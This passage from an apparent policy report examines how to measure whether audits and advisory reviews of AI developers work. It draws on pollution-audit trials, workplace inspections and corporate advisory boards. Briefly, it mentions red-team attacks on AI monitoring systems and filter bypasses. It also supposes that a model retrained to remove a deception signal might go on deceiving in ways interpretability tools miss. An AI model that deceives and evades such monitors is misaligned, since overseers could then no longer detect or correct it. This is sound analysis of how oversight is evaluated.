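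That assumption is often open to doubt. Developers that volunteer for a review may be more careful than the others and already improving faster. Brundage and colleagues worry that when only some companies take part, the responsible ones will bear costs that the others avoid, which implies that volunteers are not typical. An unreviewed developer may also read the published report and fix the same flaw, which would make the review look less useful in the comparison than it was.

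Staggered dates help with the first of these problems. Every developer agrees to a review, but the reviews start at different times, say in January, May and September, and the developers still waiting serve as the comparison. If each company's monitor improves sharply soon after its review, a common cause such as a new law becomes a poor explanation. Companies shouldn't choose their own dates, because one might ask for its review when it has a big upgrade planned. A company that knows its date may also start repairs early, and the evaluator would then wrongly count those repairs as happening without a review.

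The small number of companies limits what any such comparison can prove. Suppose an evaluator draws lots to decide which two of four developers get a review first. There are six possible pairs, so even if the review does nothing, there is a one in six chance that she draws the two companies that were going to improve most anyway. With six developers and three reviews, the chance is one in twenty. A comparison among four companies can support other evidence, but it can't show on its own whether the review worked.

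### Drawing lots within one company

A single developer has many safeguards, teams and tests, so an evaluator can randomise those instead. Suppose the monitoring system has 40 components of similar importance. The evaluator randomly picks 20 for detailed review. Six months later, new testers examine all 40 without knowing which ones were reviewed. They find serious flaws in 4 of the reviewed components and 9 of the others.

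The effect looks large, but if the review had done nothing, drawing lots would still produce a gap at least this big in the review's favour about 9% of the time. A repeat at a second developer would make the result much more convincing.

Leaving the most dangerous component unreviewed because of a lottery would be irresponsible. The evaluator can have reviewers always examine the worst risks and draw lots only among the rest, or have them review everything in random order. Engineers may apply what they learn from one component to the others, which is good for safety but narrows the measured gap between reviewed and unreviewed components. Different teams should therefore run the components where possible.

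Reviewers can also be assigned at random. Shenoy and colleagues assigned auditors to projects this way, except that nobody audited two versions of the same experiment. Without random assignment, the best auditors might have chosen the easiest projects and looked better than they were. For real reviews, an evaluator could pick each reviewer at random from a pool of qualified teams and compare the teams' results over many engagements. This would show whether one kind of reviewer, or one way of paying them, works better than another, but not whether having a review is better than having none. Researchers in other industries have run experiments of this kind.

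### A measurement plan for one engagement

The plan below is for the monitoring review, but most of it would suit any review that ends in recommendations.

| When | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The theory of change, with dates and rival explanations | Contribution analysis |
| Before | The developer's sealed list of known flaws and scheduled fixes | Separating new findings from old ones |
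| Before | The decision-makers' current plans, and their forecasts for the monitor and for a safeguard outside the review | Measuring changes of mind |
| Before | A sealed list of planted flaws, and the result of any lottery among components | Measuring detection; comparing reviewed and unreviewed parts |
| During | When the reviewers found each flaw, and whom they told first | Hoop tests |
| During | Each reviewer's separate list, handed in before they confer | Capture-recapture |
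| During | Fixes made before the report is finished | Catching effects that the final report will not mention |
| Three months | The status of each recommendation, with proof | Uptake |
| Three months | Tickets that cite the review, including those for fixes planned earlier | Process tracing |
| Three months | New forecasts and plans from the same people | Comparison with the originals |
| One year | A repeat of the main tests by people who don't know what was reviewed | Checking whether the fixes work |
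| One year | Flaws that came to light later and were within the review's scope | Checking what the reviewers missed |
| One year | Checks that the developer or others dropped after the review | False assurance |

At the one-year point, the evaluator should record how likely it is that the review caused each important fix and how much sooner the fix happened as a result, giving a range where she is unsure. An entry such as "Probably caused by the review, three to nine months earlier than otherwise" is more useful to a funder than a score out of ten.

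Neither the developer nor the reviewers should keep the sealed lists or write the final assessment, since both want the review to look successful. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent analysis of audit quality and publish the results. A foundation already paying for a review could set aside part of the grant for this.

A small review won't justify the whole plan. Planted flaws and a second review team are expensive, and a developer can add them in a later round. The sealed list of known flaws and the written record of current plans might take a few hours, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them after the reviewers report.

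## What have measured audits in other industries achieved?

Economists have tested audits and inspections in industries with enough sites to compare, mainly polluting factories and dangerous workplaces. The strongest evidence about auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, then measured the effect on pollution.

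### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

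Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They drew lots to put 233 plants under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
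- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

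Near the end of the study, the researchers also backchecked some plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no reason to expect it. These auditors had reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, but the backchecks found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% of them between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. A reading in that range lets a plant pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

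The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80% but didn't end it. Under them, 39% of particle readings still fell in the suspicious range, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, where their pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant. So the reform can't have worked only by bringing in more honest auditors.

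About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Plants under the new rules had cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants.

This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

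The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. Part of the reduction comes from a few plants that had extremely high readings under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank to 0.14 or 0.11 standard deviations, depending on the cap. They think the high readings were genuine, since those plants had a record of violations.

Duflo and colleagues could not tell which part of the reform worked, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but nobody randomised that change. The trial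 also lasted only two years, and backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment. Adoption shows that the regulator found the scheme workable, but it doesn't show that pollution fell as much outside the trial as it did within it.

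### Extra inspections in the same state

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the same four researchers tested whether more inspections would reduce pollution in Gujarat. Between 2009 and 2011, 481 of 960 plants received extra visits from the regulator's own staff and the other 479 did not. According to J-PAL, each of the 481 was certain of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of one in each of the other three, or about three visits a year. This more than doubled the rate of inspection, but compliance rose only slightly.

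The researchers attribute the weak result to which plants received the extra inspections. The trial assigned these inspections at random. When the regulator chose for itself, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, and might inspect the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random inspections therefore found fewer extreme violators, the plants the regulator was most willing to punish. Using a model of the regulator's decisions, the researchers estimate that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the finding that the extra inspections achieved little.

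The regulator's judgement was useful, but Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. They estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This fits the audit trial, in which the regulator received more truthful reports and the worst polluters cut their emissions. For someone paying for AI reviews, both trials suggest that one honest review of the system most likely to cause harm is worth more than ten more tests of a developer's safest product.

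### Safety inspections at work

Unlike auditors, workplace inspectors work for the government and can order changes. Studies of their visits are still useful here because they measured injuries, which inspections are meant to prevent.

Between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace safety regulator picked some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not inspected. At the inspected firms, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. In testimony to Congress with the same title, Levine (2012) said there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years.

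The study found no sign that inspections hurt the firms' business, but some of its estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect on employment ran from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, so large job losses are unlikely. For sales, it ran from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so inspections could have reduced revenue substantially without the researchers detecting it.

The researchers took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims rather than from the safety logs that firms must keep. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and demand better ones, so an inspection can make injuries appear to rise. In the late 1980s, after the federal regulator heavily fined a few very large American factories for poor record-keeping, the injury rates reported by factories of that size more than doubled. An AI developer that improves its monitoring after a review will probably record more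 incidents too, and an evaluator who counts them could conclude that the review made safety worse.

Levine compared the study to a clinical trial and called the evidence the "gold standard". The US Department of Labor rates the evidence as only "moderate" and the design as nonexperimental, and the department is right. The regulator chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list from which it drew them, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves by industry, region and size. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which is reassuring, but they may have differed in ways nobody measured.

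The same researchers later studied a real lottery, which the federal regulator had used to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. It included 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years. If inspections did nothing, a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the foundation calls the result "highly suggestive" rather than strong. After adjusting for the fact that inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, each inspection prevented about 0.8 serious injuries. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury avoided.

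*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a higher estimate for the same programme, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The longer period may explain some of the gap. The lower estimate also does not adjust for the 24% of comparison workplaces that inspectors visited within the next three years, which makes inspections look less effective than they were. But the researchers committed to the analysis behind the lower estimate in advance, so they could not have chosen it for its result. It seems safest to say that inspections prevented between 3% and 9% of serious injuries.

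As in Gujarat, where inspectors went mattered about as much as whether they inspected at all. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

### Which auditors report more violations?

Clothing and electronics brands often send auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits to see which kinds of auditor reported more violations. Teams with more experience or training reported more, as did teams with at least one woman. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, or when the factory rather than the brand paid for the audit.

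The last result agrees with the Gujarat trial, which makes both more believable. But this study was not an experiment, and nobody measured the factories again to check which auditors were right. A team that reports more violations may be more observant or merely stricter. A returning auditor may report fewer because she has become too friendly with the managers, or because the factory fixed what she found last time.

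The result about returning auditors is awkward for AI reviews because a reviewer who already knows a developer's systems can save weeks of learning. METR's reviews of Anthropic show no obvious sign of growing leniency, as the later ones were more critical than the first, but one reviewer's record can't settle the question. A developer could keep an experienced organisation and change some of the reviewers it sends each time.

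### Audit laws for technology

New York City passed one of the first laws to require audits of algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have the tools independently audited each year for racial and sex bias and must publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants.

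The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report on its website may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may not use such a tool at all. Outsiders can't tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so the evidence doesn't show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues also found that nearly all the published audits showed results above the level that commonly raises suspicion of discrimination. Most tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

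The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, which suggests that the city had missed most of the non-compliance.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the company has a month to respond to the recommendations and justify any it rejects. Companies published the first full set of reports in late 2024. The rules make it easier to see what companies did with the findings, but each company still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform.

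Much less is known about whether the European audits are accurate. There has been no public equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks, and for some duties it would be hard to decide what a second team should measure. The act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society, such as harm to elections, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether a platform had done so. Until somebody compares auditors' judgements, the number of favourable opinions is weak evidence of how well the platforms behave.

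### What carries over to AI developers

The evidence on who chooses and pays the auditor probably carries over best, because the conflict of interest is the same for textile manufacturers and AI developers. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose something close to Gujarat's central fund. AI companies would each contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the reviewers. This would remove the most direct financial pressure, but the Gujarat experiment tested central payment together with backchecks and random assignment, so its results don't show that a fund would be enough without them.

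AI auditing could copy backchecks fairly easily. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could repeat a random 20% of each reviewer's tests. If a reviewer had got three results wrong, the repeated tests would have a 49% chance of including at least one of them. With ten wrong results, the chance would be 89%. Backchecks would work well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a known attack still gets past a filter.

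Accurate audit reports may achieve little unless they can lead to a penalty. Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution when an accurate report could lead the regulator to cut off their electricity, but plants that faced only a warning letter mostly did not change. Most reviews of AI developers are voluntary, and the worst consequence of a bad one is usually embarrassment. That may be enough for a company trying to win cautious customers, but the Gujarat results give no reason to expect it to be enough in general.

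Levine's testimony also describes two mistakes that are easy to make when judging reviews of AI developers. The first is to credit a voluntary programme for its members' good records. Members of one American safety programme have injury rates well below average, but a firm needs a below-average rate to join and stay in, so the programme would look successful even if it did nothing. Voluntary reviews of AI developers might look successful for the same reason. The second mistake is to credit a review that follows an accident for any improvement afterwards. Injury rates tend to fall after a sudden rise whether or not an inspector comes, so a few quiet months after the investigation of an AI incident would be weak evidence that the investigation helped.

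Other features of these studies have no close match among AI developers.

| | Gujarat's plants | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers measure | The amount of a pollutant in water or smoke | A model's behaviour in a sample of tests, or the strength of an argument |
| The standard | A legal limit, such as 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke | Often the developer's own threshold, which it may not publish |
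| How many there are | 473 in the audit trial | A handful of leading companies |
| Available reviewers | 42 audit firms in the first year | A few dozen organisations worldwide, many without the right skills or clearance |
| Speed of change | The same boilers and drains for years | New models within months, and changes to the software around them within days |

The small number of AI developers is the hardest problem to overcome. The federal lottery included more than 13,000 workplaces and still could not firmly establish a 3% reduction in injuries, which are common enough to count. A trial on five or six companies could not detect an effect of that size on catastrophes, which are much rarer. Researchers could still measure whether reviewers report accurately, because each review contains many separate findings. The Gujarat evidence was also strongest on the accuracy of reporting.

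Random assignment is harder for AI audits because few organisations can judge both a model's skill at biology and a developer's system for monitoring its agents. Gujarat's auditors were largely interchangeable, since any of them could sample a drain. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last several years where auditors need a long time to learn a client's affairs. A lottery among the three or four qualified teams would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient one.

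A backcheck depends on both teams measuring the same thing. In Gujarat the second team usually arrived about ten days after the first, when the plant had hardly changed. An AI developer might alter its model or filters twice in that time. If the second team then got a different result, nobody would know whether the first team had been wrong. The developer would need to keep a working copy of the system the first team tested, including its safeguards, until the second team had finished.

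## How should advisory work be judged?

Unlike an auditor, who reports to people who can't see inside the company, an adviser works for the company, which asks the questions and may keep both the questions and the answers private. The aim of advice is to help the company make a better decision, so an adviser can do excellent work that the public never hears about.

To judge advisory work, an evaluator has to look at how the developer used the advice. Backchecks of the kind used in Gujarat rarely help, because advice often contains no measurement to repeat. The outcome is also a poor guide. If an adviser warns that a feature has a 20% chance of harming teenagers and it harms none, her warning may still have been right.

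### Four tests

- Did the developer ask before it decided?
- Did the advice reach someone with the power to change the decision?
- If the developer refused the advice, did it give a reason?
- May the adviser say in public that the developer ignored her?

To apply the first test, the evaluator needs to know what the developer asked and when. A company that has already promised a feature to its customers may still get valuable advice by asking how to make it safer, but it has mostly stopped asking whether to build it.

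For the second test, the right person depends on the subject of the advice. A product manager can act on advice about the wording of a warning, but may have no authority to cancel a launch. The right person must also have understood the advice. The evaluator can check this as she would for any review's findings.

If a developer gives written reasons for rejecting advice, the adviser can correct any misunderstanding and the evaluator can assess the reasons. A developer that never rejects advice may be asking only easy questions.

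An adviser can pass the last test while keeping her discussions with the developer confidential, as long as she has the right to disclose that it rejected her main recommendation. This right can matter even if she never uses it, because managers who know about it have to consider how a refusal would look. An adviser without it may still be very useful to the developer, but hiring her gives the public little reason to trust the developer more.

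### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, advises mainly on social media rather than AI models, but it keeps unusually good records of what happened to its advice. It issues binding rulings on individual posts and non-binding recommendations about Meta's wider rules, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the status of its recommendations on 18 August 2025, out of 317 made since 2021:

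| Status | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done the work, or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after studying whether it was feasible | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
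| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The Board reports that 74% of its recommendations are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". That covers more than implemented recommendations, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* says Meta implemented about 75%. An outsider can confirm full or partial implementation for only 34%. The 74% also doesn't quite match the table, where the first four rows come to 77% and all seven add up to 315 recommendations instead of 317.

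The 26 omitted or reframed recommendations deserve a close look because they are harder to judge than plain refusals. If Meta answers a slightly different recommendation from the one it received, it can appear cooperative without doing what the Board wanted.

The Board's own data team assigns these labels and asks Meta for proof. Meta keeps a separate count. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. In the appendix, Meta labels 21 recommendations complete, 49 in progress and 17 long-term, and says it will give no further updates on two. These figures are more recent than the Board's, but Meta is assessing its own progress.

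Evidence of the effect on users also comes largely from Meta. In *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* (2025), Meta says it measures effects mainly with internal data, while the Board independently checks selected cases using research tools that Meta provides. One check covered the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr". The Board had advised Meta to end its blanket removal of posts that applied the word to people Meta classes as dangerous. After Meta changed the rule, the Board's team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word was 19.5% higher. The rule change may well explain the increase, but events in the Middle East could also have made the word more common between the two periods compared, March to August 2024 and October 2024 to April 2025. Tracking a related word that the rule didn't cover would have helped separate the two explanations.

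Meta doesn't always consult its Oversight Board before changing policy. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. In April the Board criticized the changes as hasty and made 17 recommendations about them, according to Telegraph India's *Meta’s oversight board slams hasty policy shift on misinformation, hate speech*. Because Meta had already made the changes, the Board could only help to limit the damage.

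Later that year, Meta did seek the Oversight Board's advice in advance, about expanding Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, beyond the United States. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board advised excluding some countries or delaying the launch there, for example during armed conflict or before a major election. Because the product was at an early stage, the advice could still affect where Meta launched it. But Meta had already said it planned to expand worldwide eventually, so the Board was mostly advising on where and how to expand.

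The Board has criticized Meta in public while Meta continued to fund it. In 2024 Meta added $30 million to the trust that pays for the Board, and it has since extended the funding through 2028. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back money it has already paid in, but it isn't obliged to pay more.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI says the members will advise it, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, while the company remains responsible for its decisions. It describes regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but doesn't promise to answer advice in writing and doesn't mention any right for members to publish their objections.

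The known effects mostly concern details of features OpenAI had chosen to build. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted some of its future members about parental controls. It says they helped it decide which controls to build first and influenced the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI also says, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), that it worked with the council on a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted person to notify if they may need support. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and neither shows what it would have built without the advice.

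A plan for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT was a harder test because the council opposed the whole idea. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report based partly on unnamed sources, says members had expressed strong reservations before OpenAI told them in January 2026 that it was going ahead. They objected unanimously, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children could get access. OpenAI heard their concerns before the launch but apparently gave them little weight.

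In March, OpenAI first delayed adult mode, saying it was prioritizing other products, and then shelved it indefinitely. The council may have been only one of several influences on that decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that employees and investors had also objected, and that OpenAI had shut down its video app, Sora, the same week. The age check was also a problem because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, it mistook about 12% of minors for adults, and ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users under 18.

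Any of these could have been enough to stop the project. The council may also have had an indirect effect, if investors or staff took up its arguments. An internal document from February or March that cited the council as a reason for stopping would be good evidence that the council made a difference. Without one, an evaluator should record that the council gave a clear warning and that its influence on the decision is unknown. The public learned of the warning from leaks.

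### What resignations reveal

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with a mixed record. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

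Axon asked its board about the police trial in advance, and management knew the board's answer. The company then announced a plan more ambitious than the trial the board had rejected. So a board can pass the first two tests and still be ignored, even by a company that has followed its advice before. Outsiders learned far more from the departing members' public statement, which described the vote, than from the company's announcement. It is less clear whether the resignations caused the pause, since many other people were criticizing the plan at the same time.

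Google's external AI ethics council can't be judged on its influence, because Google dissolved it before it had given any advice. Google announced the eight members on 26 March 2019 and ended the council on 4 April, after more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, a privacy researcher, had already withdrawn, but he left before the council had advised Google, so his departure doesn't show that Google ignored its advisers.

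Advisers who resign after a dispute and publicly explain why provide strong evidence, because they give up status, and perhaps money, to do so. A lack of resignations is much weaker evidence that the company listens. Advisers may stay because they hope to win the next argument, because they enjoy the position, or because nobody told them about the decisions they would have opposed.

As an invented example, suppose half of all advisory councils are ignored, and that in a given year 10% of ignored councils and 1% of the others have a public resignation. A resignation would raise the chance that a council is being ignored from 50% to 91%. A year without one would lower it only to 48%.

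An unexplained departure is harder to interpret. OpenAI's council had eight members at launch, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, but OpenAI's page later listed six. The other two may have left over a disagreement or taken on other work. Companies could make the reasons clearer by announcing departures and letting the adviser add a sentence explaining why they left.

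### Advising and auditing the same client

Suppose a firm helps a developer design a system for monitoring its AI agents, and a year later the developer hires the same firm to audit that system. To report a serious flaw, the firm may have to admit its own mistake. Even if the firm is honest, designers who forgot that agents can start other agents will probably also forget to test for it.

The best-known warning comes from accounting. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the American energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Koivula and Tlaie blame the consulting fees, arguing that Andersen overlooked signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The consulting fees probably mattered, but the $25 million audit fee was a strong reason on its own to keep Enron happy. When Carl Bass,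 an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars a public company's auditor from also keeping the company's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audit or acting as its management, among other things. Tax advice and some other services remain legal if the client's audit committee, a group of board members, approves them in advance. The lead audit partner must hand over to someone else after five years. Accounting firms can still sell the forbidden services to companies they don't audit. The act did not end the other conflict of interest, since companies still pay their auditors.

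The argument against strict separation is that advisers know where to look. They see failed experiments and early drafts, and staff may tell them about problems that they would hide from an auditor. Accounting provides some evidence for this. In 2004 William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz reported that American companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had to correct their accounts less often. The researchers found no significant link between corrections and two services that the act had banned, systems design and internal audit. But companies that bought more of certain other, unspecified services had to make corrections more often. The study wasn't an experiment, and well-run companies may buy more tax advice, so it gives only modest support to the view that advisers make better auditors.

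AI developers have few qualified reviewers to choose from, so barring every adviser from all later audits of the same company would exclude people who are hard to replace. It seems better to bar people only from auditing systems they helped to design or repair. An adviser can brief the auditors and give them her notes, so they benefit from her knowledge without relying on her judgement of her own work. Auditors could still recommend improvements, as METR did in its review of the gpt-oss experiments. They could explain what a repair must achieve and leave the design to the developer.

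### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese report on Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI, says the work will focus on "model forensics", or analysing a model's internal calculations during training to find problems that ordinary monitoring may miss. The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it makes sense to judge the work primarily as advice.

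Goodfire's advisory work does well on timing, since OpenAI can still change the training when the findings arrive. The researchers who receive them can probably fix many faults, but they may not be able to stop a training run or delay a release. An evaluator should therefore ask who else hears about a serious finding. Mother Jones found the details of Goodfire's assessment the vaguest of the four that OpenAI announced, and those details aren't enough to judge it on the other two tests. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns, but a good paper about its methods could leave out any advice that OpenAI rejected.

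Goodfire could also be checking repairs it helped make. Suppose it finds a pattern inside a model that accompanies deception, and OpenAI retrains the model until the pattern disappears. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now deceive them in a way that Goodfire's tools don't detect. Goodfire couldn't tell which by using the same tools again. Tests by a team that had no part in the repair and used different methods would be better evidence.

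Goodfire also has conflicting commercial interests. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the company's security breaches. According to IT之家's summary of that report, Goodfire's managers declined to sell at over four times its February valuation because they thought it could be worth more as an independent company selling to several developers. That plan gives Goodfire a reason to protect its reputation for good work, but also to avoid embarrassing a large potential customer.

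Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, owns a small stake in Goodfire. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* lists Anthropic among the investors, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic invested $1 million in 2025. That is probably too little to affect Goodfire's findings, but Goodfire should disclose the investment in anything it publishes about OpenAI's models. If OpenAI wants to tell the public that a training run was safe, it should cite a reviewer who didn't help debug the run.

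## Do the benefits last after the review ends?

A developer can fix a flaw in March and bring it back in June by retraining the model. By then the reviewers who found it may have left, and the developer may not want them back. So the benefits of a review last only if:

- **The fix survives the next model.** An evaluator can check this by repeating the original test after each major release.
- **The access survives a change of mood at the developer.** She can ask whether a law or contract would still let reviewers in if the chief executive no longer wanted them.
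- **The reviewer survives without depending on one client.** She can ask how long the organisation could keep working if it lost its largest source of money or access.

### How findings expire

Some conclusions go out of date much faster than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare reviews at three levels:

| What the reviewers examined | How fast the conclusion ages | Reason |
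|---|---|---|
| The model, including its abilities and filters | Fast | New attacks, new ways of prompting and new model designs |
| The systems around it, such as access controls and logs | At a medium pace | These change more slowly than models |
| Governance, such as who can stop a release | Slowly | Companies seldom change who has authority |

These ratings are judgements, and the governance rating may be too high. Anthropic's safety framework, for example, reached version 3.2 within three years.

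Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. If a developer keeps to that pace and reviewers test its newest model once a year, on the day it comes out, their report describes the newest model for only about 30% of the year. Fixes can also be lost when new models are released. If each release has an 80% chance of keeping a particular fix, the chance that the fix is still there after three releases, or just under a year, is 51%.

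A conclusion can also become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. If someone publishes a new way to get past filters, last month's finding that a filter was hard to bypass may no longer hold.

One remedy is to put expiry conditions on every certificate, as Brundage and colleagues propose. The public usually can't see when a model or its safety settings change, so the developer would have to announce these changes. A fixed end date would also help, because new attacks can make a certificate outdated even if the model stays the same.

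Repeat reviews give better evidence. METR has reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research twice. It attacked Anthropic's monitoring system in March 2026 and OpenAI's in October, but METR's list of publications, *Updates* (2026), shows no second attempt on Anthropic's by early November. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's patches held. Repeating old attacks takes fairly little effort, but reviewers should also add new ones each time, because a developer can train a model to resist known attacks.

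The remaining remedy is continuous monitoring. A daily automatic test on the contractors' platforms would have exposed Anthropic's filter gap within a day instead of after eleven months. But automatic tests find only the kinds of failure that someone thought to test for.

### What internal auditors could do between reviews

Most of this routine work doesn't need outsiders. A company's *internal audit* team checks its controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez and colleagues write that such teams are standard at listed companies and in finance, but they found little evidence that anyone checks AI developers' organisation-wide controls in this way.

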